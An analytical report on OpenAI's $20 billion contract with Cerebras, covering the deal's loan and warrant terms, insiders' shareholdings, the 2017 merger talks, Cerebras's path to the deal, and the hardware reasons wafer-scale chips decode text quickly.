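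The claim that the loan and the shares created the order is much weaker. Here the customer lends to the supplier, which is the reverse of the usual example. OpenAI can't be paying its bills with money borrowed from Cerebras, because it has not borrowed any. When OpenAI deducts a bill from the loan, it is paying for that computing with cash it gave Cerebras earlier.

The shares return some of the money OpenAI spends with Cerebras, and OpenAI could sell them to pay part of its bills. But at the offering price, the 10 million shares it has taken were worth about 9% of the $20 billion, and all the shares it is likely to earn with the 750 megawatts were worth about 17%. OpenAI still has to find more than four-fifths of the price elsewhere, and the take-or-pay terms oblige it to pay. A company with no use for the computing would lose a great deal of money by ordering it just to get the shares.

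For 18.8 million shares to cover the whole $20 billion, each would have to be worth more than $1,060, almost six times the offering price.

The tranche tied to a $40 billion market value deserves more of the criticism. It rewards OpenAI for a rise in Cerebras's share price, which OpenAI can help cause by announcing orders or praising the product. At $185 a share, it was worth just over $1 billion. The tranche gives OpenAI a financial interest in how investors see Cerebras, so they should discount its praise, though the order can still be genuine.

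Cerebras has little evidence that very large customers will buy from it without being offered shares. Its prospectus names four significant customers: OpenAI, G42, the university in Abu Dhabi and Amazon's cloud division. G42 received two warrants for a total of about 3.5 million shares at one cent each. Cerebras has promised Amazon a warrant for 2.7 million shares, but at $100 each, so Amazon gains only if the share price is above that. The university is the exception, but Cerebras's accounts treat it as a related party of G42. Another chipmaker, AMD, also gave OpenAI a warrant.

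### What the loan paid for

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the loan pays for data centres and machines that a small supplier could not fund, and that most of the shares depend on delivery. The filings support both points. The contract was far too large for Cerebras to fund from its own cash, and in the first quarter of 2026 alone it signed data-centre leases with minimum payments of about $2.3 billion. Earlier customers had also helped to fund the company, with G42 and the university making large advance payments for their systems.

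But other investors were also willing to fund the expansion. Cerebras closed a $1 billion sale of preferred shares in February, a month after OpenAI's loan (Cerebras, 2026). The share offering followed in May, and banks agreed to lend up to $850 million. Cerebras could probably have raised another $1 billion without OpenAI's loan, though perhaps not as early or as cheaply. It could hardly have raised so much without OpenAI's order, which gave the other investors a reason to invest.

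The loan was expensive if the shares that came with it count as part of its cost. Investors in the preferred shares paid $1.014 billion and received 11.4 million shares. OpenAI lent almost the same sum and received the right to 4.5 million shares, about 39% as many, and Cerebras also has to repay the loan. Cerebras would probably answer that the shares were a reward for signing a $20 billion contract, and that the loan only triggered the award. That reading is sensible, and Cerebras accounts for the shares as a discount on the computing. But it also means that Cerebras gave up a valuable part of the company before OpenAI had bought much from it.

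The warrant is only partly tied to delivery, because 30% of it did not depend on Cerebras delivering any particular amount of computing. OpenAI had taken all of that 30% by July, when Cerebras had yet to deliver most of the 750 megawatts. The other 70% is tied to delivery, as the defenders claim, so OpenAI should earn none of those shares if Cerebras never delivers.

Even if nothing about the arrangement is artificial, it exposes each company to the other's problems. If Cerebras fails to deliver, OpenAI loses computing capacity while its Cerebras shares fall in value, and it may have trouble recovering any of the loan that Cerebras has already spent. If OpenAI runs short of money, Cerebras loses its main source of future revenue, and its share price would fall just when it might need to sell more shares.

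### Sam Altman's personal investment

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also invested his own money in Cerebras, SiliconANGLE reported in January. This investment is separate from OpenAI's shares in Cerebras. He should want a low price and strict terms for OpenAI, but as a Cerebras shareholder he would gain from a high price and a large order. This is a conflict of interest even if the deal is good for OpenAI, because he might not be able to judge it impartially.

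How serious the conflict is depends on how much of Cerebras Altman owned when OpenAI signed the contract and what part he played in the decision. Even a small stake could matter, since one-tenth of one percent of Cerebras was worth about $42 million at the offering price. The usual safeguards are for the executive to disclose the holding to the board and stay out of the negotiations, and for directors with no stake in the supplier to approve the contract.

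The terms give some reason to doubt that OpenAI negotiated leniently with Cerebras. OpenAI obtained a right to terminate, limits on sales to its competitors and a warrant that would dilute every existing shareholder, including Altman if he still held shares. If the warrant were fully exercised, a 1% stake would shrink to about 0.87%. But a shareholder could still welcome the deal, because a $20 billion order is likely to add far more to the value of the stake than the warrant takes away. Favourable terms also can't show whether OpenAI would have chosen Cerebras, or ordered as much, if Altman had never invested in the company.

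## From first talks in 2017 to the contract

OpenAI considered merging with Cerebras more than eight years before it signed the contract. This is well documented in emails that the people involved wrote at the time, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The record for the following years is thinner and consists mostly of Cerebras's filings, executives' recollections and press reports.

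### The merger idea of 2017

In the summer of 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with 55 employees. Musk was its co-chair and helped fund it. In June Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, told him that OpenAI's projects needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

On July 12 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan for catching up with Google, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he believed Google's main AI group had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, and also hardware that no competitor had. One option was a four-chip card that someone had offered to build within two years. He thought it would bring OpenAI almost level with Google. He considered Cerebras's design far better, and wrote that exclusive access to it "would put us far ahead of the competition",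 provided the chips were real. Cerebras did not deliver its first systems until 2020.

The next day Brockman met Musk and described the meeting in a text message to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between. They had talked a bit about "the reverse merger idea" for Cerebras. In a reverse merger, the company that is formally absorbed ends up in control of the combined business. Brockman did not say which company would have absorbed the other. One attraction may have been that Cerebras, an ordinary company, could raise money from investors, whereas OpenAI, as a nonprofit, had no shares to sell. Brockman added that the conversation had moved on, independently of Cerebras, to whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit.

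*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released emails, includes a July 20 update in which Sutskever listed upcoming tasks, including negotiating merger terms with Cerebras and doing more due diligence. A day later, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should be a for-profit AI research and hardware business from 2018.

The proposal came from OpenAI's staff, not Musk. OpenAI says so in its commentary, and the July 12 email supports this: in it, Sutskever told Musk that "we have a structural idea" for securing the hardware. OpenAI chose which emails to publish to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. Cerebras is incidental to that argument, so OpenAI had little reason to slant this part of the record. But the emails come from only one side of the possible merger. They include no price and no reply from Cerebras, and Data Center Dynamics'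 *OpenAI considered teaming up with Tesla to buy big chip company Cerebras* concludes that it is unclear how far the discussions went.

That headline overstates the email behind it. On September 20 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that if they decided to buy Cerebras, he expected the purchase to go through Tesla, Musk's car company. He objected because he thought Tesla's duty to earn its shareholders the best return could conflict with OpenAI's mission, and he asked why OpenAI could not make the purchase itself. The email shows that Sutskever expected Musk to favour Tesla, but not that OpenAI and Tesla had agreed on a joint purchase.

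### Why nothing came of the talks

The same email ended the negotiations between Musk and the other founders. They had spent weeks discussing a for-profit OpenAI, in which Musk wanted to be chief executive and have initial control. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that this could leave him with sole control of an extremely powerful AI. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over and he would stop funding OpenAI until its founders firmly committed to stay. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

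Brockman gave his own account as a witness when Musk's case came to trial in Oakland in 2026. According to Glitchwire's *What OpenAI Saw in Cerebras*, he testified that Cerebras's planned chips were "the compute we thought we were going to need" and that Musk was open to a deal. Glitchwire attributes the failure of the merger to the dispute over control. (It also credits Brockman with a 2017 email about "exclusive access" and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Both phrases are in Sutskever's email of July 12, so Glitchwire may have confused the two men.)

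The dispute over control is the most likely reason OpenAI didn't buy Cerebras, but the emails don't prove it. Without Musk, OpenAI had lost the obvious source of money for buying a chipmaker. Sutskever's plan allowed at most $12 million for the 5,000 GPUs, and a company that needed permission to spend that much could hardly have bought Cerebras by itself. Still, Cerebras's founders might have refused to sell, or the due diligence might have put OpenAI off. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE still described OpenAI's reason for not going ahead as unclear.

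Brockman disclosed at the trial that he had owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing a purchase, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman*. Glitchwire reports that he and Altman both invested in 2017 without telling Musk, and that Brockman testified the overlap "wasn't something on my mind". Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* puts Brockman's holding at about 78,000 shares and Altman's at about 89,000, each less than 0.05% of the company in June 2026.

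Musk's lawyers used the shares to argue that OpenAI's leaders had been enriching themselves. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about how OpenAI had changed since its founding, so the verdict does not settle whether the shares influenced the merger proposal. The shares are a reason to discount Brockman's praise of Cerebras, both in 2017 and in court.

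### "A decade in the making"

When Cerebras announced the contract in January 2026, it described the partnership as a decade in the making. *OpenAI Partners With Cerebras For 750 MW Computing Power Deal Through 2028* (Suresh, 2026) reports Cerebras as saying that its teams and OpenAI's had met frequently since 2017 to share research and other work. The Edge Singapore gives a more modest account from the companies' statement, which said they had been exploring the idea of collaborating since 2017.

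The court record confirms that OpenAI was interested in Cerebras in 2017. The only evidence for the meetings from 2018 to 2024 is the companies' own statements, but these are plausible, since a chipmaker looking for customers has good reason to keep showing its products to a leading AI laboratory. If the teams did meet frequently, OpenAI must have looked at Cerebras's machines repeatedly without placing a large order. Two customers in Abu Dhabi accounted for most of Cerebras's sales in 2024 and 2025, so OpenAI was at most a small customer in either year. The long acquaintance therefore doesn't explain the contract, and something must have changed by late 2025.

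OpenAI's reason for wanting the chips had changed since 2017. In an email that July, Sutskever wanted faster computers for training. He argued that breakthroughs usually come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments, and that faster computers would let them train bigger models in the same time. OpenAI had no chatbot then and no need to answer hundreds of millions of users. The contract of December 2025 is for inference, which barely figured in the earlier plan.

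One motive does appear in both periods. Sutskever wanted exclusive access to Cerebras's hardware to put OpenAI ahead of its competitors, and the 2025 contract bars Cerebras from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors. This exclusivity is much weaker, since Cerebras can still serve many other customers. But the email makes it easier to believe that OpenAI asked for the clause to gain an advantage over other laboratories, not only to secure its place in the queue.

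### Cerebras looks for customers

Cerebras spent its first years trying to make a wafer-sized chip work. Its founders write in the prospectus that every earlier attempt to sell such a chip had failed, and that they too "failed for a long time". Cerebras began generating revenue in 2019, but its revenue was limited before 2023. It delivered its first systems in 2020 and the second generation in 2022. In *OpenAI's side chip*, Asplund lists the company's early customers as national laboratories, drug companies such as GlaxoSmithKline and energy companies such as TotalEnergies.

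The founders blame the market for the slow start. They write that AI was unproven, few organisations trained large models, and GPUs were not yet the bottleneck. That may be true of most companies, but not of OpenAI, where Sutskever was complaining about a shortage of GPUs in 2017. OpenAI probably had a different reason for not buying the first systems. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, so OpenAI may already have had a large supplier by the time Cerebras had something to sell.

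Alvaro Filpo, whose firm Fabrica Ventures invested in Cerebras in 2022, blames the company's strategy instead. He told Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* that Cerebras was wrong to sell expensive machines when it could have sold tokens through the cloud. His criticism makes sense, though he made it with hindsight, around the time of a very successful share offering. A company that buys an unfamiliar machine has to pay in advance, adapt its software, and keep the machine even if the results disappoint, while a customer who buys tokens can try the service for a few dollars and leave the next day.

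Cerebras launched its cloud inference service in 2024. It had to pay for data centres it had not needed when selling machines, but it could reach software companies that would never have bought a machine. According to SiliconANGLE, by January 2026 it had signed deals with IBM, Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Asplund reports that it was also selling to Windsurf and Cognition, which make coding tools, in December 2025.

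These customers had not yet brought in much money. All customers other than the two in Abu Dhabi paid Cerebras roughly $71 million in 2025. Those sales fall far short of the universal demand suggested by the founders, who write that by the end of that year "everyone realized that fast AI is more useful than slow AI". The cloud service mattered more as preparation for the OpenAI contract, under which Cerebras is to host most of the machines itself. Cerebras would have been a much less credible supplier if it had only ever shipped hardware.

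### The withdrawn share offering

Cerebras filed for its first share offering in September 2024. The filing showed second-quarter revenue of nearly $70 million and a net loss of nearly $51 million, according to The Gentle Light, a news summary site. The filing also revealed that Cerebras depended heavily on G42, its main customer and an investor in the company.

About a week later, news broke that the US government was examining G42's stake in Cerebras, according to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States handled the review. It judges whether foreign investments threaten national security and can demand changes or recommend that the president block a deal. Fintool, a financial information site, attributes the concern to G42's past ties to China. An unresolved review is a serious problem for a share offering because investors can't know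 whether the government will force a major shareholder to sell or restrict the company's business with that shareholder.

Fintool also reports that the government cleared the investment in March 2025. Cerebras raised $1.1 billion privately in September 2025, at a valuation of $8.1 billion, and withdrew the offering in October.

Fintool wrongly dates the withdrawal to October 2024 and claims that scrutiny of G42 and dependence on a single customer forced Cerebras to withdraw. The wrong date makes the security review look like the direct cause. The review may well have delayed the offering in late 2024 and early 2025, but it had been over for about seven months when Cerebras withdrew in October 2025, so it can't have caused the withdrawal.

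More likely, Cerebras withdrew the filing because it had enough money for the moment and the prospectus was outdated. The prospectus described a company that sold machines, mostly to G42, and had only just opened its cloud service. The Gentle Light reports that Cerebras withdrew it after the private funding round and indicated that it would file a revised one. Cerebras did so in April 2026, when it could show investors a contract with OpenAI.

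No filing or press report connects Cerebras's withdrawal to that contract, and the company had good reasons to withdraw anyway. The dates allow for the possibility that it already expected the contract, since the two companies agreed on an outline in November. Because it withdrew, Cerebras was still private and could wait three weeks to disclose the deal, whereas listed American companies generally have to disclose a major contract within four business days.

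### From gpt-oss to a signed contract

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone can download published weights and run the model on their own computers. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main commercial models secret.

Cerebras worked with OpenAI to make gpt-oss run well on its chips. Sen (2026), in *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Systems To Power OpenAI*, points out that OpenAI also supported the models on Nvidia and AMD chips, so the collaboration did not show that OpenAI preferred Cerebras. But it let OpenAI's engineers see one of their own models running on Cerebras hardware without sharing secret weights, and it let Cerebras show what its chips did with a model that OpenAI knew thoroughly. The companies later said that the larger version, gpt-oss-120B, ran 15 times faster on Cerebras than on "conventional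 hardware", as The Edge Singapore reports. However, they were announcing a deal at the time, and "conventional hardware" is a vague baseline. The result also did not show how well OpenAI's commercial models would run.

Feldman, the Cerebras chief executive, told CNBC that the contract grew out of this work. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the interview, engineers from the two companies began having "technical conversations" while optimising gpt-oss, and these led to a term sheet just before Thanksgiving. A term sheet outlines a deal's main terms, and the parties usually sign it before their lawyers write the full contract.

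| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Engineers adapt gpt-oss to Cerebras chips and begin technical talks | Feldman's recollection; the companies' statements confirm the work on gpt-oss |
| Shortly before November 27, 2025 | The companies sign a term sheet | Feldman's recollection |
| December 24, 2025 | OpenAI commits to the purchase | Cerebras's securities filings, which give the month; The Information, citing filings, for the day |
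| January 14, 2026 | The companies announce the contract | Statements by both companies |

If Feldman's dates are right, the companies took about a month to turn an outline into a binding contract worth more than $20 billion. That is fast for a purchase that involves a loan, a share warrant and several years of construction. It suggests that both sides were in a hurry or had settled most of the difficult terms by November.

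Feldman's account, in which engineers discover how good the product is and a contract follows, is flattering to Cerebras, and OpenAI has not published its own version of the negotiations. As SiliconANGLE relays it, the account does not describe any contest with Nvidia. Cerebras did win work that OpenAI might otherwise have given to Nvidia's GPUs, but to show that Cerebras beat Nvidia in a competition for the order, Feldman would need evidence that Nvidia made a rival offer and OpenAI turned it down.

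Nvidia was interested in fast inference. On the day OpenAI made its commitment to Cerebras, news broke that Nvidia would spend billions of dollars on Groq, a startup that also designs chips for fast inference. The Information noticed the coincidence when the securities filings revealed the date of OpenAI's commitment. The Decoder describes the Groq deal as a $20 billion licensing agreement under which about 90% of Groq's staff would move to Nvidia.

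The term sheet was already about four weeks old when the Groq news came out, so the news can't have given OpenAI the idea of buying from Cerebras, but it could have affected the last days of the negotiations. If OpenAI's managers heard about Nvidia's plans in advance, they had a reason to sign before one of the few remaining independent suppliers of such chips became more expensive or was absorbed by a larger company. There is no evidence that they did hear, and many companies try to finish contracts before the end of the year.

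### Why the deal came in late 2025

Cerebras attributes the timing to a change in what customers wanted. According to the founders' letter, AI had become good enough by early 2025 for people to use it everywhere, and by the end of the year coding agents and other demanding work had made fast inference valuable. Reasoning models and agents write far more text than a simple chatbot, so faster inference could save much more waiting time than in 2020 or even 2023.

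Other companies' decisions give this explanation some support. Makers of coding tools bought from Cerebras before OpenAI's contract was public, and they had no obvious reason except speed to choose an unusual supplier. Nvidia's payment for Groq's technology is stronger evidence, because Nvidia already sold the leading GPUs and still thought a design for fast inference was worth $20 billion. Nvidia may also have wanted to remove a competitor, but it would have had no reason to pay that much unless it thought Groq's product could sell.

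The other explanation is that OpenAI was short of computing power and bought it wherever it could. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and build at least 10 gigawatts of data centres. AMD followed in October with an agreement for 6 gigawatts, and OpenAI was designing its own chip with Broadcom. Cerebras was the latest in this series of suppliers, and its contract needs no special explanation if OpenAI was signing with nearly every supplier. According to The Information, OpenAI's executives later told investors that they had made these different deals to secure enough servers for further growth.

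The shortage is a good explanation for why OpenAI made such large commitments in 2025, but a less convincing one for why it chose Cerebras. The 750 megawatts are less than 5% of the 16 gigawatts in the Nvidia and AMD plans, so they could do little to end a general shortage. They were also due to arrive slowly, in stages through 2028. A buyer that only wanted more capacity could have asked an established supplier for slightly more and avoided adapting its models to a second kind of chip.

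OpenAI's executives also treated the Cerebras deal as more important than its size would suggest. The Information reports, citing a person with knowledge of the investor presentation, that they spent extra time on it. As just another purchase of capacity, it would have been one of the least important deals on their list. They may just have thought an unusual chip made a good story for investors.

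Speed therefore better explains why OpenAI chose Cerebras, while the shortage helps explain why it was willing to spend so much on such an inexperienced supplier. OpenAI already had both concerns in 2017, when Sutskever wanted more GPUs and the fastest chip anyone could build. Cerebras had no product then, and OpenAI lacked the money to buy the company. By autumn 2025, Cerebras had a working cloud service and had run one of OpenAI's models on it. OpenAI could by then commit more than $20 billion to a single supplier, over twice what Sutskever had once thought all the hardware for human-level AI might cost.

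## Why a wafer-sized chip generates text quickly

Cerebras chips generate text quickly because they keep a model's weights in very fast memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A GPU keeps the weights in larger but slower memory beside the processor and has to fetch them again for every token. The faster memory on a Cerebras wafer holds less, so a model that fits in the memory of a single GPU package can need four wafers.

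### Prefill and decode

A language model is a series of layers, each made up mostly of large tables of weights. To predict a token, the processor turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of the first layer, passes the result to the second layer, and continues through the last layer.

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the processor works through the user's prompt, and in decode it writes the answer one token at a time. Each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic in both stages, but the processor has the whole prompt from the start, so during prefill it can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for every token in the prompt. During decode, it can't begin a token until it has finished the one before. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 passes through the model, and each pass has to read the weights again, as Lie (2024), Cerebras's chief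 technology officer, points out in *Wafer-Scale AI*.

For each token, the processor does two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. If a weight takes up two bytes, decoding for one user involves one operation per byte fetched. Recent GPUs can do hundreds of operations in the time they need to fetch a byte, and the newest can do more than 1,000. Prefill for a 1,000-token prompt involves about 1,000 operations per byte, but during decoding the GPU's arithmetic units are mostly idle. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated that decoding for only a few users occupies at most 1% of a chip's main arithmetic units.

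Engineers call prefill compute-bound because arithmetic limits its speed, and decode bandwidth-bound because memory bandwidth limits its speed. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the Chinese model Qwen3 needs about 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill. *SPAD* (2025) describes exceptions. Memory also limits prefill when a prompt has only 64 tokens, because the processor has little chance to reuse each weight. Very long prompts also put more pressure on memory. Decode can become compute-bound if the machine serves many users together.

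### The limit for a single user

In its prospectus, Cerebras describes a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, and all of them have to move from memory to the processing cores for every token.

Nvidia's B200, a package of two chips, can move 8 terabytes per second. It needs 17.5 milliseconds to read 140 gigabytes, so it can generate at most 57 tokens per second for one user. Faster arithmetic would not help, because the arithmetic units already sit idle while data arrives. The WSE-3 has a memory bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, so it could in principle read 140 gigabytes in less than seven millionths of a second and generate 150,000 tokens per second.

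The ratio of 2,625 comes from the kind of memory each chip uses and where it sits. A GPU's main memory, HBM, consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and all the data has to pass through the connections between the stacks and the processor. The WSE-3 uses SRAM, which chipmakers build into the processor itself. Each of its 900,000 cores has 48 kilobytes of SRAM and reads mostly from its own memory. A single core reads only about 23 gigabytes per second, but all 900,000 read at once.

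GPUs contain SRAM too, but not much. Going by the prospectus, a B200 has about 0.18 gigabytes, far too little to hold a large model. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon per byte, and Cerebras devotes half of the wafer to it, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an engineering analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### Why 2,625 times the bandwidth doesn't give 2,625 times the speed

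Cerebras claims a much smaller advantage in speed than in bandwidth. A caption in its prospectus gives a 2,625-fold advantage in bandwidth but repeats the January claim of at most 15 times the speed. The speed advantage is smaller because the wafer generates far fewer than 150,000 tokens per second and GPU operators can generate many more than 57.

The wafer's arithmetic speed limits decoding before its memory speed does. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops, or 125 million billion operations per second, but that is a "sparse" figure, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip can skip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Cerebras has not disclosed a figure that excludes them. Xie and colleagues divide the advertised figure by eight, the ratio they say Cerebras assumes, and get 15.6 petaflops. That is about 0.74 operations for every byte the memory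 can supply, but decoding needs one. At 140 billion operations per token, this lowers the maximum speed from 150,000 tokens per second to about 112,000.

The model's layout reduces speed far more. A 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras spreads its 80 layers over four, with 20 on each, and gives each layer its own region. A token passes through the regions in order, and while one region processes it, the other 19 on that wafer are idle for that user. Lie acknowledges that a single user gets only a fraction of the total bandwidth. If the regions are equal in size, that fraction is one-twentieth, and the ceiling drops to about 5,600 tokens per second. Moving the token between wafers also takes up to 5 microseconds each time.

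| What limits one user of the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| One B200 package, memory bandwidth only | 57 |
| WSE-3, memory bandwidth only | 150,000 |
| WSE-3, arithmetic without the sparsity allowance | 112,000 |
| The same, with one layer in 20 working at a time | 5,600 |
| The same, with four transfers between wafers | 5,000 |
| Speed Cerebras gave for its cloud service in August 2024 | 450 |

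The last step in the table is still a factor of eleven, and bandwidth can't explain it. An independent experiment on the older WSE-2 gives a good idea of the causes. In *WaferLLM*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own inference software for the WSE-2 and compared the chip with Nvidia's A100, a GPU of the same manufacturing generation. The wafer had about 7,000 times the GPU's memory bandwidth. It was up to 606 times faster on the main operation in decoding, multiplying a table of weights by a single list of numbers, and 39 times faster on a complete model with 13 billion parameters.

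He and colleagues traced the first loss to cores that could not fully overlap reading with calculating, cores at the edge of the wafer that had too little work, and the time partial results took to cross the wafer, which may require passing through hundreds of cores. Using more cores could even slow decoding. An 8-billion-parameter model generated about 2,700 tokens per second on 420 by 420 cores but only 2,240 on 660 by 660, because the results had further to travel.

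They attribute much of the second loss to each core's small memory, which forced them to split the model into stages that were often idle. Their software was also immature, and model designers had chosen layer widths to suit GPUs. Better software and models designed for the wafer should reduce some of these problems, which is one reason the joint development in OpenAI's contract could matter.

GPU operators split each layer across several GPUs, which read their pieces simultaneously. Eight B200 packages together have 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, enough in theory for 457 tokens per second. But the GPUs have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and they all wait while this happens. Lie cites measurements by the software company Databricks in which two H100s, an earlier Nvidia GPU, used 60% of their memory bandwidth and eight used only 25%, so four times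 the hardware gave 1.7 times the speed.

Davies and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula. The time per token is the longer of two times, one for the arithmetic and one for reading memory, plus the time the chips spend waiting for each other:

time per token = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + waiting time

For a model with 70 billion parameters at about one byte each, 128 chips that each read 4 terabytes per second could read all the weights in roughly 140 microseconds. But the formula also assumes three exchanges between the chips in each of 80 layers, at 1.5 microseconds per exchange, which adds 360 microseconds. The chips therefore spend over 70% of their time waiting. They generate about 2,000 tokens per second, and even infinite memory bandwidth could not raise that above 2,800.

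Davies and colleagues, who work for Nvidia, assume that communication delays match the shortest that specialised hardware has demonstrated. They also leave out software delays, so 2,000 is an upper limit for GPUs rather than a speed customers can buy. Their formula still explains why Cerebras's advantage is so much smaller than the bandwidth ratio. They found that doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth of current GPU memory would make decoding much faster, but that further increases would help less and less because waiting would take up most of the time.

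The wafers have a rough ceiling of 5,000 tokens per second, about eleven times the rough ceiling of 457 for eight B200s. That is close to the claimed maximum of 15 times, but neither machine reaches its ceiling, and the ratio changes with the model and the number of GPUs.

### How Cerebras built a chip the size of a wafer

Engineers had wanted chips this large for decades. In the early 1980s Trilogy Systems, founded by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, raised about $230 million to build wafer-scale chips but gave up without a product. Cerebras had to solve several problems that manufacturers normally avoid by cutting the wafer into separate chips.

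The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time. Manufacturers repeat the same pattern across the wafer and leave empty strips between the copies, where a saw usually cuts them into dies, the small rectangles that become individual chips. The WSE-3 consists of 84 identical dies in a 12-by-7 grid. Cerebras and its manufacturer, TSMC, run wires across the strips so that a core at the edge of one die can send data directly to its neighbour on the next. These links are less than a millimetre long, and Lie estimates that they use about a hundredth as much energy per bit as the links between GPUs. The finished chip measures 46,225 square millimetres and contains four trillion transistors.

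Every wafer has defects. A maker of ordinary chips can throw away the bad dies or sell them as slower models, but a manufacturer that needed a flawless wafer would almost never get one. Cerebras made its cores very small, so that a defect disables little, and included spares. Xie and colleagues count 970,000 cores on each wafer, of which Cerebras uses 900,000. Connections route data around faulty cores, so software can treat the wafer as a complete, regular grid. Cerebras also adapts the upper layers of wiring to each batch of wafers. This raises the cost, but it makes nearly every wafer from TSMC good enough for a working system.

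The CS-3, the machine built around the chip, has to feed about 25 kilowatts into the wafer and remove the same amount as heat, roughly what a dozen electric kettles produce. The circuit board directly behind the wafer supplies the power through 84 converters, one for each die, because current fed in from the edges would be hard to get to the middle. The silicon and the board expand by different amounts as they warm up, and over 21.5 centimetres the difference could crack an ordinary package, so Cerebras puts a flexible connector between them. A water-cooled copper plate is pressed against the other side of the wafer, and the two can slide past each other as they expand.

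The cooling makes the machines harder to house. Water enters the CS-3 at about 21°C, according to Xie and colleagues. Nvidia's GB200 racks accept water at up to 45°C, which many sites can supply without refrigeration for much of the year. The CS-3 also needs almost three times as much water per kilowatt. Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma has a large plant to chill the water. OpenAI probably pays part of the cooling cost, since its contract passes utility bills on to it.

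Using identical dies also limits how fast the wafer can exchange data with the outside. A GPU maker can line the edge of a chip with circuits for sending data to other chips. Cerebras would have to put these circuits in all 84 dies, including those in the middle of the wafer, where they would take up space and connect to nothing. The CS-3 therefore has only 150 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to the outside, a sixth of what each Nvidia Blackwell GPU has for exchanging data with its neighbours.

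### What fits into 44 gigabytes

An entire WSE-3 wafer has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Xie and colleagues compare this with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an improved version of the B200 generation, which has 288 gigabytes of HBM in a single package, more than six times as much.

The 140 gigabytes in the example need at least four wafers, while a model with 20 billion parameters fits on one, as Cerebras explained when it opened its cloud service in 2024. The weights have to stay on the wafers because fetching them from elsewhere at 150 gigabytes per second would take almost a second for every token, far slower than a GPU. Only the intermediate results travel between wafers, and these are small enough for the slow connection. Lie puts the traffic for the 70-billion-parameter model at less than a tenth of the available bandwidth.

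Users' conversations also take up memory. When a model processes a token, it calculates two sets of numbers, known as keys and values, that it uses again when processing later tokens. The machine stores them in the key-value cache so it doesn't have to recalculate them for the whole text each time. The cache grows with every token in the conversation, and each user needs a separate one. During decode, the processor has to read both the cache and the weights.

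For Llama-405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, Davies and colleagues calculate that one user with 64,000 tokens of context needs 15.75 gigabytes of cache. Context is all the text the model has to take into account, including its own earlier output. Thirty-two such users need 504 gigabytes, more than the model's weights take up at one byte each. At that size, the model alone needs ten wafers, and with the 32 caches it needs 21.

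Coding agents normally have long contexts because they read files, error messages and their own previous steps. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from these tools and found a median input of roughly 96,000 tokens. They write that Cerebras builds its service around an assumed average of 64,000. They suspect this figure is lower because Cerebras's public service, which accepted at most 128,000 tokens in May, loses users who need more. Their sample isn't representative of all AI use, but it covers the work for which OpenAI said it wanted Cerebras.

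Model designers can shrink the cache with techniques such as grouped-query attention, in which several parts of a layer share the same keys and values. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) reports that this technique reduces the demand on both memory capacity and bandwidth. Cerebras attaches a server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory to each system, where it can store the caches of users who are not waiting for an answer. Moving a 15.75-gigabyte cache back onto a wafer takes at least a tenth of a second, which is acceptable once per request but too slow to repeat for every token.

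Frontier models need far more memory. Burke writes that a model with 2 trillion parameters would occupy 23 wafers. Those wafers hold 1,012 gigabytes in total, so his figure only works if each weight takes up half a byte, and it leaves almost no memory for the cache. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, needs at least 20 systems with a context of one million tokens, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. Forty systems draw about one megawatt.

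On that estimate, OpenAI's 750 megawatts would power about 750 copies of such a model and handle about 190,000 requests at once. OpenAI's models may be smaller or have more compact caches, so the real number could be quite different. Still, OpenAI has 900 million weekly users, so the estimate suggests that Cerebras machines will serve selected products rather than all of ChatGPT.

Cerebras will have trouble adding memory, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Its first wafer held 18 gigabytes, its second 40 and its third 44, even though the third had about 50% more transistors for logic than the second. Xie and colleagues report that TSMC's next generation of manufacturing does not shrink SRAM cells at all. Cerebras is considering bonding a wafer with additional memory on top of the processor wafer, but nobody has done this with a working chip of that size.

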